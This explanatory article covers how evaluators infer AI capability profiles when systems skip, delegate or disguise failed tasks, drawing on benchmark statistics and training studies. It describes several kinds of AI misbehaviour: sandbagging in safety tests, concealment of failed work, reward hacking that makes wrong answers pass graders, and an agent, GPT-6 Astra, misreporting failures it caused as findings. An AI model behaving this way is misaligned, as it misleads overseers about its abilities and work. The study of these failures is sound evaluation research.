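# Inferring the Capability Profile of an AI System That Hides or Avoids Its Weaknesses

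## Capability, performance, and weaknesses that do not show

A capability profile describes how well an AI system performs on each of a range of abilities, such as arithmetic, planning, or reading a diagram. Evaluators usually build one from test scores. This works when the system attempts every task and the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it works badly when the system skips the tasks it is poor at, hands them to something else, or turns in a failed attempt that looks finished. The evaluator then has to infer the weaknesses from indirect evidence. Much of the method for doing so comes from neuropsychologists who study patients with brain injuries and from test designers who have to account for questions that pupils leave blank.

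OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how uneven a current system can be. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents (models that work through a job in many steps, using tools) completed research tasks without human intervention. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The report's subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to the irregular line between what AI does well and what it suddenly fails at. VentureBeat's *frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the phrase to the researcher Ethan Mollick.

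The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models' capabilities were uneven in a different way. Models kept improving on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weaknesses are easy to miss in work that is hard to check, so it is unsurprising that in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

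OpenAI's two percentages depend on which tasks the researchers chose to hand over, so they do not measure what the agents are able to do. OpenAI raised the same point about another of its figures. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) noted that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

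The choice of tasks can raise an overall success rate even when ability stays the same. In an invented example, agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and never get better at either. If a tenth of the tasks they receive are monitoring tasks, their overall success rate is 30%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and raise that share to half, the rate climbs to 52%. A system that skips tasks it is bad at inflates its score in the same way, but the evaluator may not know that any selection took place.

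### What a system does and what it could do

Performance is what a system does on a given test. Capability is what it would do successfully if it tried, under stated conditions such as which tools it has. An evaluator can see performance in a log but has to infer capability.

The stated conditions matter because they determine what counts as "the system". If a model has a filter that blocks every chemical formula, the model and filter together cannot output a formula, although the model alone still can. Similarly, a model may have different arithmetic capabilities with a calculator than without one, so a claim about "the model's arithmetic" is incomplete until someone says whether the calculator is included.

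Performance often falls short of capability for ordinary reasons. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar situations with unstated rules, by changing two API settings and leaving the model itself unchanged. One setting retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model can also fail an item because its output varies from run to run, the wording is ambiguous, or the grading software misreads the answer. The paper therefore treats a single failed item as an observation and uses "capability" only for a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

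Performance can also overstate capability. A model trained on the test questions can recite the answers, and one that guesses on a four-option test will get about a quarter of the questions right.

A definition of capability has to average over many trials to handle both kinds of noise. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays well above a baseline, even after small changes to the question and the prompt. It also separates latent capabilities, which better prompting or direct steering of the model can draw out, from absent ones, which the model would need further training to acquire. This distinction is useful for interpreting a bad score. But averaging doesn't work when a system avoids a task, because there are no results to average.

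### "If it tried"

On the conditional account of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Philosophers of AI have recently extended this account to models, on which a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output, whether or not anything mental is involved. An evaluator can test this by changing the question. Suppose a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes, and it correctly answers "10:55". If the model is trying to work out the arrival time, its answer should change when the departure moves to 9:50 but not when only the passenger's name changes. A model that answers "10:55" whatever the departure time is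 not adding times, and its one correct answer is no evidence that it can.

With such a test, the evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the responses that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. This account explains the effects of safety training well, for example. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech makes it try far less often, but probably does little to change what it would write if it did try.

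Avoidance is harder for this account to handle, because a system that avoids a task never tries it. Suppose a model faces 100 integrals, attempts 40 and gets 38 right, a success rate of 95% on its attempts. If it attempted those 40 because they were the easy ones, that rate describes only easy integrals and leaves out the 60 that might have exposed a weakness. The problem is worse if the model attempts none. There are then no instances of "when it tries", so the record neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the model would succeed.

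When a system avoids a task, an evaluator can try to get it to attempt the task by changing the prompt or running trials that do not allow skipping. This gives evidence about the system under the new conditions, which may not be the ones that matter in use. Some systems may also not attempt the task under any prompt. Philosophers have argued for decades, without agreement, over cases like whether a man can swim if he would swim well once in the water but is too afraid ever to go in. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this question and can report separately how often the system attempts the task and how often it succeeds when it does.

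### Profiles and demand levels

Success rates alone do not make a capability profile, even when the system hides nothing. A system might fail at serving code more often than at monitoring simply because the serving tasks were harder. To compare abilities, the evaluator needs to know each task's demand level, which is how much of a particular ability it requires. Adding two prices requires a little arithmetic, working out compound interest by hand requires more, and both require almost no spatial reasoning. A capability profile estimates, for each ability, the demand level at which the system starts to fail. This point is only loosely defined, because success usually declines gradually as demands rise.

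A profile of this kind should predict results on tasks the system has not yet seen, which a list of old scores does poorly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) found that task demands predict models' success on unseen benchmarks, and that as few as six dimensions of demand gave comparably good predictions. The next section covers how evaluators turn scores into such profiles.

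Most tasks require several abilities at once, so a failure does not show which one was lacking. For example, a model that reports the wrong growth rate from a sales chart may have misread the bars, or read them correctly and divided incorrectly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, separates these causes by intervening on the earlier step. The evaluator first runs the task unchanged, then supplies the correct output of the earlier step, then supplies a false one. If the model gets the growth rate right once it has the correct sales figures, the problem was in reading the chart. The run with false figures measures how much an error in the earlier step harms the final answer. The method can only isolate earlier steps that the evaluator has listed, so a failure in an unlisted step will still look like a weakness in the final one.

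Evaluators also miss weaknesses that they never test for. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) sorted the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by the most advanced mental function each one tests. Nearly all of them tested nothing more advanced than functions such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions tested less explored functions, namely adapting to new rules and reasoning about other people. A wider set of tests would fix this problem, but it would help less with a weakness that the system's own behaviour hides.

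### Avoidance, compensation and concealment

A man who reads poorly asks the pharmacist to read a leaflet aloud to him. This is avoidance, which means skipping, delegating, refusing or replacing a task instead of attempting it. At home he takes the right pills because he knows each box by its colour. This is compensation, which means succeeding at a task without using the ability it was meant to test. At the bank he looks over a contract, understands little of it, and tells the clerk that he has read it and it is all clear. This is concealment, which means attempting a task, failing, and presenting the result as a success.

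An experiment by Mineault and colleagues supplies an AI counterpart. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess puzzles in which one move gives checkmate, and ran the request ten times on each. The models could write the code for a board with pieces that a user can drag around. Yet they could not do the whole task reliably, most often because the puzzles themselves were invalid. One app, built with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, showed a position with White to move and Black already in check, which cannot happen in a legal game. A working interface around broken puzzles fits the definition of concealment: the attempt failed, and the product looked like a success. (Newer models may well manage this particular task, as the researchers themselves expected.)

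Claude Code could have handled the same request differently. It had already imported chess software that could check whether a position was legal. If it had used that software to filter out illegal positions, the app would have worked through compensation. That would have served a user who wanted to practise chess well, but it would have revealed very little about whether the model itself could tell a legal position from an illegal one. The model could also have built the board and left the user to supply the puzzles, which would have been avoidance.

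Avoidance, compensation and concealment look different on a score sheet. A system that avoids a weakness leaves a blank or answers some other question. A system that compensates for one gives a correct answer, but the answer is evidence of a different ability from the one the question is meant to test. A system that conceals one gives an answer that a hurried grader marks correct and a careful grader marks wrong. Stricter grading therefore catches concealment but not compensation, and it can't help with a blank because there is no answer to grade.

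The distinction between avoiding a weakness and compensating for it depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If an agent passes one step of a project to a second agent and the project succeeds, the first agent avoided that step but compensated on the project as a whole. Both descriptions are right, so an evaluator has to say which task she is scoring.

### Sandbagging, and what a blank can mean

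Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's capability, which hides a strength rather than a weakness. A pool player who misses easy shots until the stakes go up is sandbagging, and so is a model that deliberately gives wrong answers about dangerous chemistry in a safety test. Someone who overlooks a hidden weakness will overestimate the system and trust it with work it cannot do, whereas someone who overlooks sandbagging will underestimate it and think it harmless when it isn't.

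A model that declines to look for a security flaw in a program may be unable to find such flaws, or it may be holding back. How much the refusal should change the evaluator's view depends on how likely each kind of system was to decline. If a weak system would decline this task nine times in ten, and a strong one that sandbags would do so just as often, the refusal does not change the relative odds of those two possibilities. If she has good grounds to rule out sandbagging, and knows that strong systems otherwise decline such tasks one time in ten, the same refusal favours weakness by nine to one. Developers may also have trained the model to decline everything on the topic, in which case its refusal is not evidence about its skill.

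None of the three words for hidden weakness implies intent. A driver who has had a few bad moments on the motorway may start taking back roads and sincerely say that she likes the scenery. A model can acquire a similar habit, without any plan to hide anything, if its training rewards a polite refusal or a confident finish more than a visible failure. Nor does the system have to detect its own failure to conceal it. Mineault and colleagues cite several studies in which models overestimate their own abilities, and they attribute the chess failure to poor self-monitoring. Nothing in their account suggests that the models recognised the puzzles as broken and delivered them anyway. Sandbagging does imply intent, since "deliberately" is part of its definition. To call a low score sandbagging, an evaluator needs evidence that the system could have done better and that it underperformed on purpose.

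## How a capability profile is estimated when every task is attempted

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of the index. Someone choosing a model by the index alone would not have known this.

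A total score can also make two models look alike when their strengths differ. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and 164 on the index. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167.

A model's score on Epoch's work tasks is also a total. It is the share of grading rubric items that the model's output satisfied, so it doesn't show which items those were. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65% in an October round, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warned in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have satisfied the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. That round also had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026)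 in *The Epoch Brief*, so a poor result on one task could move an average by several points.

### Fitting a curve to successes and failures

To build a profile, an evaluator needs a rating of how much of each ability every task demands, a record of which tasks the system got right, and a curve that relates demand to success. To measure arithmetic alone, for example, she rates each problem from 0 (no arithmetic) to 5 (very hard arithmetic), runs the system on all of them, and calculates the success rate at each level. The rate normally falls as the level rises. She estimates the system's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

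The curve comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the demand level of the task, and θ (theta) is the system's ability, measured on the same scale. The difference θ − d is how far the system's ability exceeds the task's demand, and it is negative when the system falls short. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to turn this difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope, a, sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get harder.

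When ability equals demand, the chance of success is 50% whatever the slope. With a slope of 1, a surplus of 2 gives an 88% chance, and a shortfall of 2 gives 12%. With a slope of 3, a surplus of 1 gives a 95% chance, and a shortfall of 1 gives 5%.

Fitting the curve means finding the θ and a that make the observed record most probable. Suppose a system attempts 100 problems at each level from 1 to 5 and solves 95, 88, 73, 50 and 27 of them. The best fit is an ability θ of 4 and a slope a of 1. The system's average score is 67%, but this depends on the mix of problems. If the evaluator added 900 problems at level 5 and the system solved them at the same rate as before, the average would drop to about 41%, while the ability estimate would stay at 4.

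A system with an ability of 4 succeeds at only half of level-4 tasks. If a job requires 95% reliability, the system can only handle tasks up to level 1.

Test designers usually work out how hard a question is from how many people get it right. That is reasonable for school pupils, who change little as a group from year to year, but each new release changes the population of AI models and therefore the difficulty estimates. If the evaluator rates each question's demands from its content instead, she can profile one system without reference to any other, but the whole profile then depends on those ratings.

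The estimate also applies only to the test conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that ARC-AGI-3's creators found that OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark with a powerful harness (the tools and software around a model) and 63% with the standard one. If an evaluator pooled the two sets of runs, the resulting curve would not describe Astra's performance with either harness.

### When a task needs several abilities

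For tasks that draw on more than one ability, the evaluator has to decide how surpluses and shortages combine. An additive model sums or averages them before applying the curve, so a surplus in one ability offsets a shortage in another. A weakest-link model uses only the ability that is weakest relative to the task's demands. Suppose a system attempting a word problem has a surplus of 2 in language and a shortage of 2 in arithmetic. Its chance of success is 50% under the additive model, because the two cancel out, but about 12% under the weakest-link model with a slope of 1, because only the arithmetic shortage counts.

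The right model depends on the task. A crossword solver with a large vocabulary can make up for being bad at puns, but a cook can't follow a recipe in a language she can't read, however well she cooks.

The choice also affects what an evaluator can learn from a result. If the weakest ability determines the result, a success is evidence that every required ability was good enough, but a failure shows only that at least one was not. If strong abilities can compensate for weak ones, a success may hide a severe weakness. To measure the abilities separately, an evaluator needs tasks that combine the demands differently, such as hard arithmetic in simple language and easy arithmetic in difficult language. Existing benchmarks make this harder because their hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once.

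Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used a formula that covers both models and everything in between:

combined surplus = −(1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τ × surplus))

The average runs over all the abilities the task requires. As τ (tau) approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain average, and as τ grows, the result approaches the worst single value. The researchers chose τ = 1. In the word problem above, that gives a 21% chance of success, which is closer to the weakest-link answer than to the additive one.

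### Predicting results on new tasks

The largest of these studies is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which introduced a method called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published it in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The researchers wrote 18 rating scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one easy sum, though the arithmetic is no more advanced.

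The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and ran 15 language models on all of them. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, which reduces failures caused by other weaknesses. They estimated the knowledge of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B at 4.3.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each language model to predict its success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. This avoided committing to an additive or a weakest-link model. The researchers scored each forest by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Coin-flipping scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores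 1.

The random forest averaged 0.84 on kinds of task it had trained on, 0.81 on new kinds of task, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar kinds of task but dropped to 0.79 on new kinds. So the ratings seem to capture something general about what makes a question hard. A score of 0.75 is high enough to help decide which results a person should check first, but too low to justify relying on any single prediction.

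Most of the drop on new benchmarks came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers attributed this partly to a shortage of hard questions, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, so the shortage will be worse for the models of late 2026. If a system never starts to fail, the evaluator can only set a lower bound on its ability.

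### Recovering known profiles

Nobody knows the true profile of a real model, so an estimate can't be checked against it. Prunty and colleagues therefore tested their method on invented systems whose profiles they had set.

The researchers began with 18 capabilities relevant to work in general, such as planning and working memory, and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on each. The two raters showed almost no agreement on two capabilities, so the researchers dropped them: attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They merged the other 16 into eight broader abilities, because test results cannot separate capabilities that the same questions always demand together. After these steps, 19,535 questions remained.

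The researchers simulated the answers of 20 synthetic agents and tried to estimate the agents' profiles from them. The correlation between true and estimated values ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight abilities. When plain averaging replaced the compromise formula, the correlation fell to 0.61 for "information integration and control", which every question required. An ability that every task requires in similar amounts is hard to measure, because there are few tasks without it to compare against.

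In the simulation, relative strengths were also easier to recover than overall level. The model includes a constant for how easy the test is in general. When each agent had its own constant, the correlation was 0.92 for the shape of the profile but only 0.12 for its overall level, because raising every ability and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. When all the agents shared a single constant, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98.

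Prunty and colleagues point out that they used the same assumptions to generate the answers and to analyse them. The test shows that the method works if real systems behave as the formula assumes, but it doesn't show whether they do.

They then profiled six real systems from Google and OpenAI. All six were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, instrumental reasoning (roughly, working out how to use things to get a result) and object permanence (keeping track of things out of view). Raw scores barely showed this pattern. The systems averaged 59% on questions that required factual memory and 57% on those that required instrumental reasoning, but the ability estimates were 5.6 and 1.2. The averages were close because nearly every question required both abilities, so both were calculated from almost the same questions. The fitted model could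 separate the two abilities only by using which demands were high when the systems failed.

The gap between 5.6 and 1.2 is not fully reliable, because the researchers did not design levels to be equivalent across scales. The three lowest estimates were also the hardest to separate from estimates of other abilities, so some of the failures that the method attributed to instrumental reasoning may reflect weaknesses in other abilities. Comparing two systems on the same scale is more reliable. On planning actions, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37.

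### Human baselines and untested weaknesses

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework that makes different abilities comparable by measuring each against people. It covers ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system might beat 95% of people on memory and 20% on attention, which is easier to interpret than scores of 5.6 and 1.2.

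A percentile does not show the demand level at which the system starts to fail, so it can supplement a fitted curve but not replace it. The framework is still a proposal, illustrated with hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

Any fixed list of abilities will miss weaknesses that its designers did not think of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to find such weaknesses by having one model invent tests for another. The "scientist" model proposes a type of task, writes code to run and score it, and adjusts the difficulty. A filter discards proposals too similar to earlier ones. The "subject" model then attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability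 and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks for about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. Few people would have thought to test such simple arithmetic after seeing it solve the puzzle. Newer models may not have this flaw, but the search method does not depend on it.

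Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks to be valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. The automatic judge was slightly too lenient, though, and agreed with people less on very difficult tasks. A lenient judge can miss hidden weaknesses because it is more likely to pass a failed attempt that looks finished. A scientist model may also share its subject's blind spots, especially when they are the same model.

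### What the estimates take for granted

If a model recites a memorised answer to a level-5 question, that answer counts as strong evidence of high ability when the curve is fitted, so a modest number of leaked hard questions can distort a profile. ADeLe's rating for unusual questions helps detect this, and DeepMind's private tasks should help prevent it. Tests can have other faults. Mantell and Stewart reported that in October 2026 Epoch's reviewers graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

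Demand ratings from language models are another weak point. GPT-4o's ratings for ADeLe correlated well with the consensus of five people, at 0.86 on average, but five is a small panel, and the disagreement between Prunty and colleagues' two raters shows that some abilities are much harder to rate than others. Comparisons between systems are still valid if a rater places every question one level too high, but if it misses the spatial demands of certain puzzles, a system with poor spatial reasoning will appear to be bad at something else.

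GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the ADeLe study, and its results were the easiest to predict. They were also the easiest to predict with two methods that did not use GPT-4o's ratings, which suggests that the finding is not simply circular.

The most serious assumption is that every recorded success or failure comes from a real attempt using the intended method. This assumption failed in a pilot experiment that Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run on other models. Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, and 22% of runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Skipped tasks raise a similar problem, which the section on scoring them covers.

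Successes can mislead too. Demand ratings describe what a task requires of a person, but Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that a model may write code by matching familiar patterns where a programmer would plan. DeepMind's framework deliberately scores what a system accomplishes, with any built-in tools included, and ignores how the system does it. Burnell and colleagues concede that counting the tools is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

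Concealment can shift an estimate greatly. Suppose a system has a true ability of 2 with a slope of 1, so that its success rate falls from 73% at level 1 to 5% at level 5. If half of its failures look good enough for the grader to accept, the recorded rates run from 87% down to 52%, and the fitted curve gives an estimated ability of about 4.8. The only visible clue is that the recorded rate levels off near 50% instead of continuing to fall. Guessing on true-or-false questions would produce the same pattern, so the evaluator would have to read the answers to find the cause.

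## How training teaches systems to avoid tasks and cover failures

A fitted profile assumes that the system made a real attempt at every task. Whether it did depends largely on its training, especially on how the training scores a wrong answer compared with no answer. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model therefore becomes more likely to leave blanks if they score better than errors, and to produce errors that look right if those score as well as right answers.

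### When skipping pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and a skip earns nothing. If the system's chance of getting a task right is p, an attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

points. Attempting beats skipping when this is above zero, which works out as

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the system should attempt a task only if its chance of getting it right exceeds 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should never skip a task, because even a wild guess has a higher expected score than a blank.

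Unlike skipping a task, delegating it can earn points. If delegating earns s points on average, the threshold rises to (c + s) / (1 + c). For example, if errors carry no penalty and the system gets credit for the work of a stronger helper that is right 80% of the time, the system should keep only the tasks on which its own chance of success is above 80%. It would delegate a task that it could do correctly 75% of the time, so delegation alone does not prove inability.

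The rule also assumes that the system can estimate p accurately, since a penalty discourages attempts that are likely to fail only if the system can recognize them. If the system puts its chance at 90% when the true figure is 50%, then with a penalty of 3 it will attempt the task and lose an average of one point per attempt.

### What common tests reward

Most popular benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

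Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses will get about 64 right and 36 wrong, and the one that leaves blanks will get 60 right and none wrong. If the test counts only correct answers, the guesser ranks higher. If each error also loses 3 points, the guesser scores about −44 and the other model still scores 60.

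Models can make plausible guesses because of pretraining, the earlier stage in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

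"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An evaluator could also run the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% to see whether the model answers fewer of them as the threshold rises, and whether its answers become more accurate. A model that answers everything at every threshold is either ignoring the instruction or badly overconfident.

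The argument shows which policy scores best under a given rule, but developers may not have trained a particular model under that rule. They can use one rule to reward a model in training and then report its scores on benchmarks that use another. Kalai and colleagues' case therefore also depends on the claim that developers tune models to do well on leaderboards, which is plausible but truer of some developers than others.

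### Training a model to delegate

A developer can also directly reward a model's decision to skip a task. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small open models to choose, before answering, between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger model. To find out what each model could do, the researchers had it try every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right answers, because a guess is more likely to be correct.

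These labels set a threshold much as a penalty does. If a model gets a maths question right 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries. Training will therefore often teach it to attempt questions it usually gets wrong.

The researchers compared two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a written response containing the correct decision, with or without an explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning and decision, and earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise. They then tested each model's abilities again, since training might have changed them, and compared its decisions with the new results. Their main measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision, so a model that always attempts the task cannot score above 0.5 out of a possible 1.

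Before training, the four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on maths. Reinforcement learning raised their scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. Two OLMo2 models started higher, at 0.67 and 0.74, and both reached 0.89. Science scores rose less, from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69.

After reinforcement learning, the models kept on average 101% of their earlier performance on maths problems and 102% on science problems. After fine-tuning on the bare decision, they kept 34% and 20%. Fine-tuning on examples that included explanations did less damage, and those models kept between 83% and 91%. Training a model to hand over tasks it cannot do can therefore leave it unable to do tasks it previously could. If an evaluator finds that a delegating model also fails when made to attempt the task, the model does have a weakness, but the training to delegate may have caused it.

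A sensible rate of skipping is also weak evidence that a system skips the right questions. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of maths questions and was able to solve 81.8%. But it chose correctly whether to attempt a question 79.0% of the time, so it would have done slightly better by attempting everything. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

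Some of what the models learned carried over to new subjects. After reinforcement learning on science questions, the two smallest models scored 0.79 and 0.78 when deciding whether to attempt or delegate maths questions. Transfer from maths to science was weaker, at 0.63 and 0.51. The same two models were also tested on 722 Python programming problems, which their delegation training had not covered. Before that training, both attempted every problem, although a single try succeeded only 56% of the time for one and 68% for the other. Afterwards they attempted between 83% and 92%, which still included many problems that a single try would not solve. Their delegation scores rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63, while their coding ability stayed about the same.

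Delegation hides the smaller model's weakness from anyone who sees only the final answers. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of maths questions correctly by itself. When it could pass questions to a 235-billion-parameter model, the pair answered 80% correctly, close to the 86% that the large model scored alone.

Greater ability alone does not seem to make a model delegate well. In a control experiment, *EdgeWise* (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-9B to be better at its tasks and then taught it how to delegate, without rewarding it for delegating at the right moments. This version performed worse than one trained with that reward. What an agent delegates therefore reflects its training as well as its abilities.

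### Models that skip too little

Without special training, many models skip too few questions. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that as developers of that period scaled up and tuned their models, the models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Part of the apparent gain in helpfulness came from giving wrong answers to questions that earlier models had left unanswered.

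A year later, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, for example, and others leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or point out that it is missing. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones.

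The same study found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than versions without the training to reason at length. The drop appeared even in maths and science, which such training usually emphasises. Giving the models more room to reason made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them abstain even less. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its final answer, so an evaluator who reads only final answers will miss some of that doubt.

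Kirichenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They tested released versions of the Tülu 3 models from successive stages of training and found that this stage made abstention worse. Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but their models became better at knowing when to hand over a question. The results probably differ because Tülu 3 earned rewards for correct answers, while Yang and colleagues' models earned them for deciding correctly whether to answer.

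*AbstentionBench* is only indirect evidence about whether models avoid their weaknesses. Nobody can work out a dog's dose without knowing its weight, so a model that answers anyway is handling missing information poorly, but it might still decline tasks beyond its ability. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. An automatic judge decided which responses counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A carefully written instruction made the models abstain more, which suggests that some of their failure to abstain was default behavior.

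### When a failure can still earn the point

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader recognises them. Suppose it accepts a share q of the system's wrong answers. An attempt earns the point with probability p + (1 − p)q, and attempting scores better on average than abstaining when that probability exceeds c / (1 + c). With a penalty of c = 3 and a grader that accepts half of all wrong answers, the system should attempt any task on which its real chance of success is above 50%, down from 75% with a grader that catches every wrong answer. If the grader accepts three-quarters of wrong answers, the same penalty no longer discourages any attempt that has even a slight chance of being right.

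Training can therefore raise a score by making answers right more often or by making wrong answers more convincing. If a model gets a task right 10% of the time, and half its wrong answers come to look good enough to pass, its chance of earning the point rises to 55%. It would have to be right more than five times as often to gain as much through correct answers alone. On the tasks a model does worst, convincing failures may be much easier to learn than correct answers.

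This is one form of reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as training that produces unintended solutions because they earn a high reward. It can also happen when people grade the answers. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers harder for people to catch.

It is difficult to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because the two usually agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made them conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer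 honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed those preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

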